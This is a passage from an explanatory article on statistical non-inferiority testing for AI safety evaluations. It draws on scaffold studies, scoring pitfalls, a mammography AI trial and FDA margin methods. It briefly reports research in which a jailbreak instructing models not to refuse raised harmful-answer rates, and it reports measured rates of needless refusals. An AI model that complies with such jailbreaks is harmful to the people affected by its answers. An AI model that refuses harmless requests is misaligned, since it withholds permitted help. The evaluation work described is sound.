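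Gringras registered the plan publicly beforehand. It included a margin of 2 percentage points in either direction, which Gringras considered the smallest change that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. After exclusions, 60,112 of the 62,808 runs remained.

Pooled over all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with multi-agent. Both scaffolds were equivalent to direct use, meaning the data ruled out a change of 2 points or more in either direction. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

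Map-reduce clearly failed the 2-point margin but would have passed a ratio margin of 1.5. Its failure rate was 31.4%, against 24.1% for direct use, a ratio of 1.30. Even if the gap were 8.1 points, the ratio would be only about 1.34.

### What pooling hid

The pooled ratio of 1.30 describes none of the four benchmarks well.

| Benchmark | Unsafe, direct | Unsafe, map-reduce | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
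| BBQ (bias) | 9.2% | 17.5% | 1.9 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 16.5% | 35.8% | 2.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | 25.5% | 17.1% | 0.7 |
| Sycophancy | 66.2% | 65.8% | 1.0 |
| All runs pooled | 24.1% | 31.4% | 1.3 |

With a margin of 1.5 for each benchmark, map-reduce would have failed on bias and on misconceptions. To see why it passes when pooled, let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the ratios for each category, and let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be each category's share of the reference's failures. If both configurations face the same mix of tasks, then:

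pooled ratio = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + …

Categories in which the reference often fails therefore dominate the overall ratio. The sycophancy questions made up about a sixth of the direct runs but produced about 45% of the failures, and their ratio of 1.0 pulled the overall ratio towards 1.

This is worrying when the common failures are mild and the rare ones severe. Suppose that, in a million runs, the reference from the running example leaves unwanted files behind 190 times and wipes a disk 10 times. A candidate that leaves unwanted files behind just as often but wipes a disk 50 times has a pooled ratio of 240 ÷ 200 = 1.2, so it passes even though it wipes disks five times as often as the reference.

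The difference between failure rates also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Gringras's pooled figures weight every question equally, so TruthfulQA, which had the most questions, counts the most. If each benchmark had equal weight, map-reduce's drop would be about 5 points instead of 7.3.

Even a single benchmark can include both a harmful change and a beneficial one. Map-reduce did better on XSTest and OR-Bench largely because models refused fewer harmless requests; GPT-5.2's rate of needless refusals, for example, fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer of the dangerous requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%, so the share it failed to refuse tripled from 5.6% to 16.8%.

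Pooling the models hid as much as pooling the benchmarks did. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to sycophancy fell by 16.8 points (from 49.0% to 32.2%), while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points (from 11.0% to 29.8%). The pooled result rose by only 0.4 points. DeepSeek V3.2's rate of biased answers to ambiguous BBQ questions rose more than tenfold, from 2.7% to 28.9%. Chance cannot credibly explain all of these differences, since a test of whether the scaffolds affected every model equally gave a p-value below 10⁻⁹⁴.

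The two scaffolds that passed also lowered safety on some benchmarks. Multi-agent lowered it by 7.6 points on BBQ but raised it by 4.1 on TruthfulQA, and ReAct lowered it by 5.2 points on XSTest and OR-Bench. Only four of the eight single-benchmark comparisons between these scaffolds and direct use met the 2-point margin. The pooled result also averages six models, while a developer deploys one, so it would not justify using ReAct with Mistral Large 2, whose overall score fell by 2.8 points.

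Gringras also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well differences between the models' average scores would hold up with other scaffolds and benchmarks. The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. Gringras concluded that nobody should base a deployment decision on a single combined safety score. That seems right for these four benchmarks, although a better-designed set might give a more reliable score.

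### Question formats and scoring rules

Some of map-reduce's drop probably came from the question format. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and the model rarely kept the answer options when it split a question into parts. To test this, Gringras restored the options for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. This reversed 40% to 91% of the drop in four models, and none of it in Llama 4.

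Whether the loss matters depends on the tasks in the estimand. The loss is a real defect of the configuration if people will send the system multiple-choice questions. Otherwise, the test has partly measured a problem that users won't encounter.

Format can even reverse a comparison. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras asked 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The share of safe answers rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy when the questions were open-ended. Now imagine a developer who wants to replace GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6:

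| Format of the sycophancy questions | GPT-5.2 fails | Claude Opus 4.6 fails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice | 42.9% | 57.9% | 1.35 |
| Open-ended | 40.0% | 25.0% | 0.63 |

The replacement looks a third worse in one format and more than a third better in the other. It is unclear how much of this difference reflects the models' behaviour, because a simple program scored the multiple-choice answers and another AI model judged the open-ended ones.

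The scoring method alone can produce large errors. An earlier version of the study used a program that searched for keywords typical of refusals. The program tended to mistake long explanations of a refusal for partial compliance. It flagged 160 of 407 intermediate answers as leaking information, while an AI judge flagged 18. Gringras found that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

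Programs that extract multiple-choice answers can also miscount failures. Llama 4 often discusses several options before choosing one. On one set of BBQ questions, scoring its last stated answer instead of its first raised its score from 76.7% to 93.0%, which cut its failure rate by more than two-thirds. The change hardly affected the other models, so this kind of error would not cancel out in a ratio. Another program treated the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, which produced a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks. Fixing the program reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the mistake only by reading the raw answers, which suggests that a regulator should require laboratories to check a sample by hand.

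Gringras acknowledges several limits to the study. It tested bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals rather than catastrophic harms, on six models as they stood in February 2026. The scaffolds were simpler than commercial ones and could not retrieve outside information. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested and also the main tool for building the testing software. Excluding its results reduces map-reduce's drop to 5.6 points and makes the small drops with ReAct and multi-agent statistically insignificant. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, and the low scores on them may simply mean the questions are strict.

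About a quarter of the study's direct answers were unsafe. At the running example's baseline of 2 in 10,000, the whole study would have produced only about 12 failures. The study is good evidence that averaging and scoring can distort a comparison, but its high failure rate also makes it weak evidence about how much a scaffold changes the rate of a rare and dangerous failure.

### Runs without a usable answer

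Some runs produce no scorable answer. A laboratory can count these runs as failures or leave them out, and Gringras did both for the multiple-choice benchmarks. Each ratio below is a configuration's failure rate divided by the failure rate for direct use.

| Model and scaffold | Unreadable answers, direct and with scaffold | Ratio if they count as unsafe | Ratio without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, ReAct | 1.0% and 3.4% | 1.26 | 0.89 |
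| Claude Opus 4.6, map-reduce | 0.3% and 5.7% | 1.95 | 1.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, map-reduce | 3.2% and 1.1% | 1.81 | 1.94 |

ReAct makes Gemini look less safe under one rule and safer under the other. At least some of Gemini's unreadable answers had little to do with safety. They were most common with one access provider, where output length was limited. According to Gringras's post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), a similar problem arose in a joint exercise in late 2024, when government AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same mathematics test on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to output limits and the way their software read the answers.

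Clinical researchers have argued about the equivalent choice for decades. They can analyse everyone who entered a trial or only those who followed its rules, known as the *per-protocol* set. According to a presentation from EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the drug industry, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gave the two analyses equal importance in 2000, but by 2024 Lynggaard and colleagues saw no continued role for the per-protocol set in non-inferiority trials. The EMA is now replacing its old advice with the draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the new guideline would cover estimands and missing data.

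The two groups in a per-protocol set may no longer contain similar patients, because those who drop out of one group can differ from those who drop out of the other. Similarly, if an AI candidate's answers become unreadable mostly on difficult tasks, excluding those answers gives the candidate an easier test than the reference.

A better way to choose, given in the FDA guideline, is to consider what the event indicates about the outcome. If a patient stops taking a drug because it is toxic, researchers can count that as a treatment failure. If data that would have been meaningful are not collected, they are missing. But Fletcher and colleagues report that specialists still disagree about whether a mishandled laboratory sample counts as missing data.

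When failures are rare, counting every run without a usable result as a failure and counting every such run as safe both work poorly for AI. Suppose the candidate and the reference both fail in 2 of every 10,000 runs, but another 20 of the candidate's runs and 10 of the reference's are unreadable. If unreadable runs count as failures, the ratio is 22 ÷ 12 = 1.83, and a candidate as safe as the reference is rejected because of its formatting. Now suppose a candidate would fail in 4 of every 10,000 runs, but half its runs crash before reaching the dangerous step. If those crashes count as safe, the candidate will show only 2 failures and appear as safe as the reference, but it will show 4 once the developer fixes the crashes.

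A sensible rule would use the log of what the agent did to classify crashed runs. A run would count as a failure if the agent did something unsafe before it crashed, even if its final answer is unreadable. The laboratory would repeat other crashed runs on the same task and report how many it repeated. If the candidate crashes much more often than the reference, or keeps crashing on the same tasks, the regulator should withhold a verdict until the developer explains why.

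A run can also finish normally but test the wrong configuration. In Gringras's study, 2,000 answers to the sycophancy questions came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro, so Gringras excluded them. Such substitutions are especially dangerous in a non-inferiority test because they can make the configurations look more alike. The FDA warns of a similar problem in clinical trials: when patients in both groups stop their assigned treatment or take other medicines, the groups can look more alike for reasons unrelated to the original treatments.

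Suppose a provider sends half of the requests meant for a candidate to an old model that fails as often as the reference, in 2 of every 10,000 runs. If the candidate itself fails in 3.6 of every 10,000 runs, it will appear to fail in 2.8. Its measured ratio is then 1.4, below a margin of 1.5, although its true ratio is 1.8. Laboratories should therefore record which model answered each request.

### One threshold or one for each kind of harm

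A regulator concerned about several harms can set a single threshold for all failures together or a separate one for each category. A single threshold takes less testing, because every failure counts towards the same total. Its medical equivalent is a composite endpoint, such as "stroke, heart attack or death". In the summary of its guidance on trials with several endpoints, the FDA advises researchers to examine the effect on each component carefully. A combined total can hide an increase in one kind of failure, as with the disk-wiping candidate.

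Separate thresholds would catch that candidate if the test were large enough. The FDA's full guidance warns that the risk of a false conclusion grows with the number of endpoints unless researchers adjust for it. Whether that applies to separate thresholds depends on how the regulator combines the results.

Suppose there are ten categories, and each test has a 2.5% chance of passing a candidate whose failure rate is exactly at the margin. If a pass in any one category were enough, a candidate at the margin in all ten would be approved about 22% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. If the candidate has to pass in every category, one that is too dangerous in even a single category has at most a 2.5% chance of approval, however many other tests there are, because that category's test would have to wrongly pass it. For this reason, researchers need no adjustment for multiple tests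 when a drug must succeed on every endpoint, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *FDA explains how to use secondary endpoints in clinical trials*.

The cost falls on safe candidates. If each test has 90% power and the ten results are independent, a safe candidate's chance of passing all ten is:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So about two-thirds of such candidates would be rejected. The chance of passing would be higher if the results tended to rise and fall together, but never more than 90%. To restore an overall chance of 90% with independent results, each test would need about 99% power, which takes roughly 70% more runs per category by the standard large-sample formula. Splitting the failures into categories increases the number of runs needed further. If the running example's 2 failures in 10,000 were spread evenly over ten categories, each baseline would be 2 in 100,000, and a laboratory would need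 ten times as many runs to see the same number of failures in each.

Loosening the individual tests would be a poor way to reduce the number of runs. With two independent categories, a regulator could let each test pass a borderline candidate 15.8% of the time, and a candidate that is borderline in both would still pass both tests only 2.5% of the time. But a candidate that is borderline in one category and very safe in the other would pass both almost 16% of the time.

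Fewer categories are better. A regulator could set separate thresholds for perhaps three severe harms and a single threshold for everything else. With four independent tests at 90% power each, a safe candidate would pass about 66% of the time instead of 35%, and a fall in minor failures could no longer offset a rise in any of the three severe harms. The regulator would have to choose those three before seeing the data, since a developer who chose them afterwards could move the worst results into the pooled group.

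## Testing that a candidate is not worse by more than the margin

Once a regulator has settled which failures and which runs count, a laboratory still has to decide whether its counts are good enough for a pass. It does this by testing two hypotheses about the true risk ratio, *R*. With a margin of 1.5, they are:

- Null hypothesis: *R* ≥ 1.5, so the candidate is too dangerous.
- Alternative hypothesis: *R* < 1.5, so the candidate is within the margin.

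The candidate passes only if the laboratory can reject the null hypothesis that the candidate's true ratio is 1.5 or higher. The laboratory rejects it when the top of the 95% interval is below 1.5. A candidate whose true ratio is exactly 1.5 will therefore pass only about 2.5% of the time, because that is how often a 95% interval falls entirely below the true value.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

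The more familiar significance test has the opposite null hypothesis, that the two configurations are equally safe. Suppose a laboratory runs each configuration 10,000 times and counts 2 failures for the reference and 6 for the candidate. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.29, so the difference is not statistically significant, even though the candidate failed three times as often.

A bad test is also the most likely to produce that phrase. A developer who runs each configuration ten times will probably see no failures at all, even if the candidate is a hundred times as dangerous as the reference. The same developer would fail a non-inferiority test, because ten runs cannot rule out a ratio of 1.5. The non-inferiority test therefore puts the burden of proof on developers and gives them a reason to collect more data. However, some safe candidates fail because nobody tested them enough.

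AI developers often don't state a margin in advance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the larger, more expensive original. The claims came from research papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None stated a numerical margin in advance, and five gave too little information for a reader to assess them numerically.

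*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided test for evidence that a changed model has become less accurate. The test can detect small losses, which makes it useful for flagging problems. But as Singh argues, a test that finds no loss does not certify anything, because with few enough test items no loss is detectable. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) follows the same principle in an experiment that had no margin, treating intervals that include zero as showing no detectable effect rather than as evidence of equivalence.

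The confidence bound on the change must also be within the margin, not just the observed change. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that let a cheaper model, Jev, handle some of their steps. The original rule allowed the observed success rate to fall by at most 2 percentage points, and agents built on Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi all met it. When the confidence bound had to meet the same limit, Kimi failed because its data were compatible with a fall of 5 points.

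### The interval for a ratio

Ratios are lopsided. Halving a failure rate and doubling it are equally large changes, but 0.5 is closer to 1 than 2 is. Logarithms remove the problem, because ln 0.5 is −0.69 and ln 2 is 0.69. Statisticians therefore usually calculate the interval for the logarithm of the ratio and then convert it back. If the candidate fails *a* times in *m* runs and the reference fails *b* times in *n* runs, the formulas are:

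standard error = √(1/*a* − 1/*m* + 1/*b* − 1/*n*)

95% interval = exp(ln(observed ratio) ± 1.96 × standard error)

In the running example, suppose the laboratory runs each configuration 640,000 times. The reference fails 128 times, a rate of 2 in 10,000, and the candidate fails 141 times.

1. The observed ratio is 141 ÷ 128 = 1.10, and its logarithm is 0.097.
2. The standard error is √(1/141 + 1/128 − 2/640,000) = 0.122.
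3. The interval for the logarithm is 0.097 ± 0.239, or about −0.14 to 0.34.
4. Converted back, the interval for the ratio is about 0.87 to 1.40.

The upper bound of 1.40 is below 1.5, so the candidate passes. With a margin of 1.3, the same data would be inconclusive because the interval contains 1.3. The evidence against a true ratio of 1.5 or more is strong (p = 0.006), but the evidence against 1.3 or more is weaker (p = 0.087).

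The number of runs affects this formula almost entirely through the number of failures. The term 2/640,000 is about five thousand times smaller than the other two together. A laboratory that ran each configuration only 10,000 times on harder tasks and still counted 128 and 141 failures would get almost the same interval.

To pass, the candidate's observed ratio has to be well below the margin, to allow for chance. If the reference has 128 failures and the margin is 1.5, the candidate can have at most 151 failures, a ratio of 1.18, whereas a ratio of 1.5 would be 192 failures. This gap narrows as the number of failures grows.

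### What the interval can show

The table gives five possible results with a margin of 1.5.

| Runs of each configuration | Failures, reference and candidate | Ratio | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640,000 | 128 and 96 | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.98 | Pass, and safer than the reference |
| 640,000 | 128 and 141 | 1.10 | 0.87 to 1.40 | Pass |
| 640,000 | 128 and 160 | 1.25 | 0.99 to 1.58 | Inconclusive |
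| 640,000 | 128 and 256 | 2.00 | 1.62 to 2.47 | Worse than the margin |
| 2,560,000 | 512 and 614 | 1.20 | 1.07 to 1.35 | Pass, but worse than the reference |

Whether the candidate with 160 failures is approved can depend on the choice of null hypothesis. Its p-value for a difference from the reference is 0.06, so a conventional test would find no significant difference, and a careless regulator might approve it. It fails the non-inferiority test because the true ratio could be as high as 1.58.

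An inconclusive result does not prove that the candidate is too dangerous, so a regulator could reasonably let the developer collect more data. But the rules for doing so must be set beforehand. Otherwise, a developer could keep repeating a failed test until a candidate that is too dangerous passed by chance.

In the last row, the candidate is worse than the reference by between 7% and 35%, which is within the 50% margin. Results like this become common as tests grow, because a large enough test will detect any real worsening, however small. In Gringras's study of scaffolds, for example, the drop in safety with ReAct was statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.017) but still within the margin of 2 percentage points. A regulator who approves such a candidate should at least disclose publicly that it is worse.

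### Non-inferiority, equivalence and superiority

The same interval also shows that a candidate is *superior* if the upper bound is below 1. Because any superior candidate is also non-inferior, a laboratory can test for non-inferiority first and then for superiority without making the threshold for either test stricter.

*Equivalence* means that the candidate is neither much worse nor much better. With a margin of 1.5, the true ratio has to be between 0.67 (1 ÷ 1.5) and 1.5. The usual method, *two one-sided tests*, requires one test to reject ratios of 0.67 or less and the other to reject ratios of 1.5 or more. If each test has a 5% error rate, the candidate passes when the whole 90% confidence interval for the ratio is inside the range.

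Equivalence is usually the wrong goal for a safety regulator because it penalises improvement. The candidate with 96 failures has a 90% interval of 0.60 to 0.94, which is entirely below 1, so it is demonstrably safer than the reference. It would still fail the equivalence test because the interval extends below the test's lower limit.

Testing for equivalence makes more sense when a change in either direction would be a problem. Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, wanted to show that Resemble AI's detector of AI-generated speech works equally well whoever is speaking. They tested it on 10,240 recordings and required the 99% interval for each difference in accuracy to be within 2 percentage points of zero. The detector was right 97.9% of the time for men and 98.7% for women, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.4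 to −0.1 points. Because the interval excludes zero, the difference was statistically significant, but the groups were still equivalent by the paper's rule.

The results look worse as ratios, and both observed ratios are above 1.5. The detector made errors on 2.1% of recordings of men and 1.3% of recordings of women, a ratio of about 1.6. For speakers from the western and eastern US, the error rates were 2.3% and 1.3%, a ratio of about 1.8.

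Müller and colleagues also split their recordings of real people reading harmless sentences into two random halves of 1,280. The halves failed the equivalence test, with an interval from −2.7 to 0.8 points, even though they differed only by chance. Failing an equivalence or non-inferiority test can simply mean there was too little data.

A rule also has to state its error rate, because conventions differ. *CoVeR* (2026), which tests a way for AI search agents to check their work less often, allows a 2.5% error rate for non-inferiority but 5% for equivalence, where it uses 90% intervals. If the regulator in the running example used a 90% interval, the upper bound would fall from 1.40 to 1.35 with no new evidence.

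### When a score method is better

The log-ratio formula estimates the standard error from the observed failure rates, even though the test is meant to assess what would happen if the true ratio were at the margin. This makes little difference when failures are plentiful, but the observed rates are unreliable when failures are scarce. If either configuration has no observed failures, the formula requires dividing by zero.

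*Score methods* avoid this. To test a margin of 1.5, the laboratory first finds the pair of failure rates with a ratio of exactly 1.5 that best fits the data. It then calculates the standard error from those rates and checks whether the observed counts differ from them by more than chance would plausibly explain. The Farrington–Manning test does this for a single margin. The Miettinen–Nurminen interval repeats the process for every possible ratio, with a small correction for sample size, and keeps the ratios that the test does not reject.

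In the running example, the best-fitting rates with a ratio of 1.5 would give about 108 failures for the reference and 161 for the candidate. The score interval and the log-ratio interval from the same counts both run from 0.87 to 1.40. The two methods give different results when counts are small. If the reference fails 8 times and the candidate never does, the log-ratio formula gives no interval, while a score method gives an upper bound of about 0.48.

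Score methods are therefore the better default, especially when there are only a few dozen failures or one configuration has many more runs than the other. They still rely on an approximation, so an exact test is safer when there are only a handful of failures. The log-ratio formula is still useful because anyone can check it with a calculator.

### When both configurations run the same tasks

The formulas so far treat the two sets of runs as unrelated. But a laboratory can usually give both configurations the same tasks, and some tasks are dangerous for both. A paired analysis uses this. Imagine that the 640,000 runs cover 640,000 different tasks, with one run of each configuration per task, and that the results are as follows:

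| | Reference fails | Reference doesn't fail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate fails | 100 | 41 |
| Candidate doesn't fail | 28 | 639,831 |

The candidate still fails 141 times and the reference 128 times, so the ratio is still 1.10. But the 100 tasks on which both fail can't make either look worse. The evidence about which is safer comes from the 69 tasks on which only one of them fails:

paired standard error = √((41 + 28) ÷ (141 × 128)) = 0.062

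This is about half the unpaired value of 0.122, and the 95% interval narrows from 0.87–1.40 to 0.98–1.24. The candidate would pass even with a margin of 1.3. How much pairing helps depends on how often the configurations fail on the same tasks. If they had never done so, the paired formula would have given the same result as the unpaired one.

Singh used published results from 1,707 comparisons of compressed and original models to measure how much pairing reduces the number of test items needed to compare accuracy. A typical comparison would need 1,855 paired items to show equivalence within 2 percentage points, or 7,722 if the analyst ignored the pairing. The reduction ranged from a factor of 2.3 on one benchmark to 14.7 on another.

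The saving depends on how often the two models disagree, and models with similar scores can disagree often. Singh compressed the same model with two methods and gave both versions 1,000 mathematics problems. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of the problems one version was right and the other wrong. At that rate of disagreement, showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 problems. Nobody knows whether two configurations of an AI agent would share most of their rare failures, and a laboratory shouldn't assume they would without a pilot study.

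### Repeated runs of one task

Few laboratories have 640,000 different tasks. They are more likely to have a few thousand and to run each one many times. Those repeated runs are not independent evidence about how the configuration behaves in general. If a task contains a trap that the agent tends to fall into, a hundred runs of it may produce several failures, all with the same cause. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives a formula for the loss of precision:

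effective number of runs = *n* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *k* is the number of runs per task and *c* is the correlation between two runs of the same task. (The paper writes the formula for a single group of *k* runs.) Even a tiny correlation can matter. Suppose the laboratory runs 6,400 tasks 100 times each, and all the failures come from 2% of the tasks, each of which produces a failure in 1 of every 100 runs. The overall failure rate is 2 in 10,000, and the correlation is just under 0.01, but the 640,000 runs give only as much information as about 325,000 independent runs.

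If this applies to both configurations and their dangerous tasks are unrelated, the interval in the running example widens from 0.87–1.40 to 0.79–1.54, so the same counts of 128 and 141 no longer pass.

A common remedy is to resample whole tasks. The laboratory draws 6,400 tasks at random from its own list, allowing repeats, and includes all the runs of both configurations on each task drawn. It calculates the ratio, repeats this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the ratios as its interval. Because each task includes the results of both configurations, the method also captures the benefit of pairing. *ETA* (2026), which tests a way to speed up AI agents, resamples its tasks 20,000 times and warns that treating the steps within a task as independent would make the intervals too narrow. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) offers a non-inferiority test for clustered data, although its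 margin is a difference rather than a ratio.

Müller and colleagues used 640 sentences, each of which appears in 16 recordings, but calculated their intervals as if all 10,240 recordings were independent. If the detector tends to fail on particular sentences or voices, these intervals may be too narrow.

A legitimate way around this is to limit the conclusion to the tasks tested. If the regulator wants to know only how the configurations behave on 500 named tasks, those tasks are not a sample from a larger set, and fresh runs of each one are independent evidence. But the result would not extend to other tasks, and regulators usually care about those.

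### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used a ratio margin to test an AI system. In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard or screening with AI, and excluded 19 from the analysis. The AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

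The danger was that screening would miss cancers, so the main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. According to MedPath's copy of the trial's registry entry, *A Randomized, Single-blinded, Controlled Trial on the Efficacy of Mammography Screening*, the trial would succeed if this rate was "not more than 20% larger" with AI. This margin, a ratio of 1.2, was based on a trade-off between interval cancers and radiologists' workload, according to the entry.

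ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts:

| | Women | Interval cancers | Rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-supported screening | 53,043 | 82 | 1.55 |
| Standard double reading | 52,872 | 93 | 1.76 |

The ratio is 0.88, and Gommers and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The log-ratio formula gives the same interval from these counts. Since the upper limit of 1.18 is below the margin of 1.2, AI-supported screening was non-inferior.

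The observed reduction of 12% was not statistically significant, because the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Non-inferiority requires only that the data rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they did. An equivalence test would have failed, because the rate with AI might be much lower than the standard one.

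Gommers and colleagues give a p-value of 0.41 next to the word "non-inferior", but that figure matches a test of whether the two rates differ at all, so it doesn't show that the evidence for non-inferiority was weak. The relevant hypothesis to test is that the true ratio is 1.2 or more, and for that the log-ratio formula gives a p-value of about 0.02.

AI-supported screening still passed only narrowly. Two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper bound to 1.21 and made the result inconclusive. If both groups had had the standard rate of 1.76, the upper bound would have been about 1.33. With so few interval cancers, a method exactly as safe as double reading would pass only about a quarter of the time, so AI-supported screening needed a lower observed rate than double reading to pass.

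The other results help explain why a health service might accept this level of uncertainty. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut the reading workload by 44%. An interim analysis had found a ratio of detection rates of 1.2 (interval 1.0 to 1.5, p = 0.052), which the researchers presented as evidence that detection had not declined. That conclusion was sound because the interval's lower bound was 1.0, but the lack of a significant difference would not have justified it.

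### Margins in recent AI papers

Several AI papers from 2026 use non-inferiority tests, including *CoVeR* and the paper on agents that hand steps to Jev. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests whether compressed coding models solve as many tasks as larger versions. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a faster way of running a model makes it answer harmful requests more often.

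| Paper | Outcome | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoVeR* | Correct answers | 2 points | Passes, but one test is inconclusive at 1 point |
| *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* | Completed tasks | 2 points | Two of three models pass |
| *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* | Solved coding tasks | 3 points | One size passes clearly; two narrowly miss, with p-values of 0.051 |
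| Potraghloo and colleagues | Harmful answers | 3 points | Two of three models pass |

All four margins are differences, and only the last concerns a safety failure. The models in that study are *mixtures of experts*, which process each word or part of a word with a few of their many subnetworks. Using even fewer makes them faster. Potraghloo and colleagues sent 472 harmful requests to several such models, with a jailbreak that told the model not to refuse. When Qwen1.5-MoE used three subnetworks instead of four, the share of requests it answered harmfully rose from 46.6% to 65.0%. On 101 requests, the answer changed from safe to harmful, and, by subtraction, about 14 changed the other way. Accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

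Their remedy, SafeStart, uses the full number of subnetworks for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer. With SafeStart, the rate of harmful answers on 889 new requests was above the original rate by 0.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.8 for OLMoE and 2.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's observed increase was within the 3-point margin, but it did not pass because the data could not rule out an increase of more than 3 points.

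A margin of 3 points is strict in this setting. When Potraghloo and colleagues reran unchanged models with the requests in a different order, the share of harmful answers changed by as much as 2.75 points. They chose the margin after running the first two models, but they fixed the analysis of the 889 new requests before generating any answers.

These three models gave harmful answers to between 24% and 47% of the original 472 requests, so an increase of 3 points corresponds to a ratio of only 1.06 to 1.12. A margin of 3 points would be far too loose at the running example's baseline of 0.02%.

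## How the size of the margin is justified

The same failure counts can pass with a margin of 1.5 but be inconclusive with a margin of 1.3. A regulator therefore needs a reason for the margin it chooses, and a developer whose candidate narrowly misses it will ask for that reason.

Medicine has a standard way to justify a margin when testing whether a new drug works, but nothing comparable when testing whether a drug does harm, which is closer to the question about AI failures.

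### M1 and M2

Researchers usually run non-inferiority trials because an effective drug already exists and it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo instead. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) starts from how well the existing drug works. *M1* is the effect that researchers assume the existing drug has, compared with a placebo. A new drug that is worse than the existing one by M1 is no better than a placebo. *M2* is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept. It cannot exceed M1, and it usually becomes the trial's margin.

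The FDA used this method for tenecteplase, which dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. The comparison drug was alteplase.

1. Past trials suggested that alteplase cut the risk of death to 0.78 times the risk on placebo, or lower. The 0.78 is the cautious end of the confidence interval, so M1 is a reduction of 0.22.
2. The new drug had to keep at least half of that reduction, so M2 is 0.11.
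3. The risk of death on tenecteplase could therefore be at most 0.89 times the risk on placebo.
4. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gives the margin: at most 1.14 times as many deaths on tenecteplase as on alteplase.

In the trial, the upper confidence bound was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

M1 is an estimate from evidence, and the FDA enforces it strictly, because a trial that cannot rule out a loss of M1 gives no assurance that the new drug works at all. M2 is a judgement, so the FDA is more flexible about it. It might accept a trial that ruled out a loss of 52% of the old drug's effect when the planned limit was 50%. It may also allow a larger M2 if the outcome is reversible or the new drug has fewer serious side effects.

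Trials of heart drugs usually set the margin to keep half the effect. The FDA acknowledges that a stricter M2 might be clinically reasonable, but it would usually make the trial too large to run. So even in the standard method, the margin depends partly on how large a trial researchers can run.

### Fixed margins, synthesis and constancy

Researchers can combine the old trials with the new one in two ways. In the *fixed-margin* method, they calculate M1 from the cautious end of the old trials' confidence interval, choose M2, and test the new drug against M2. In the *synthesis* method, they set only the fraction of the effect that the new drug must keep, and analyse the old and new data together as if they came from a single trial.

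The fixed-margin method is stricter because it assumes bad luck in both sets of data at once. If *H* is the standard error from the historical trials and *N* is the one from the new trial, the methods in effect use these standard errors for the new drug's advantage over placebo:

fixed margin: *H* + *N*

synthesis: √(*H*² + *N*²)

Suppose patients on the old drug died 0.70 times as often as patients on placebo, and patients on the new drug died 1.05 times as often as those on the old one. Multiplying the ratios suggests that the new drug's risk is 0.735 times the placebo risk. If the standard errors of the log ratios are 0.09 and 0.12, the combined standard error is 0.21 with a fixed margin and 0.15 with synthesis. With a fixed margin, the upper bound on the new drug's risk relative to placebo is 1.11, so the drug might be worse than placebo. With synthesis, the upper bound is 0.99, so the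 drug passes.

The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method. It gives researchers a single number to plan around, and its strictness leaves some allowance for changes since the old trials. The FDA also accepts the synthesis method for testing M2 if researchers carefully justify their assumptions.

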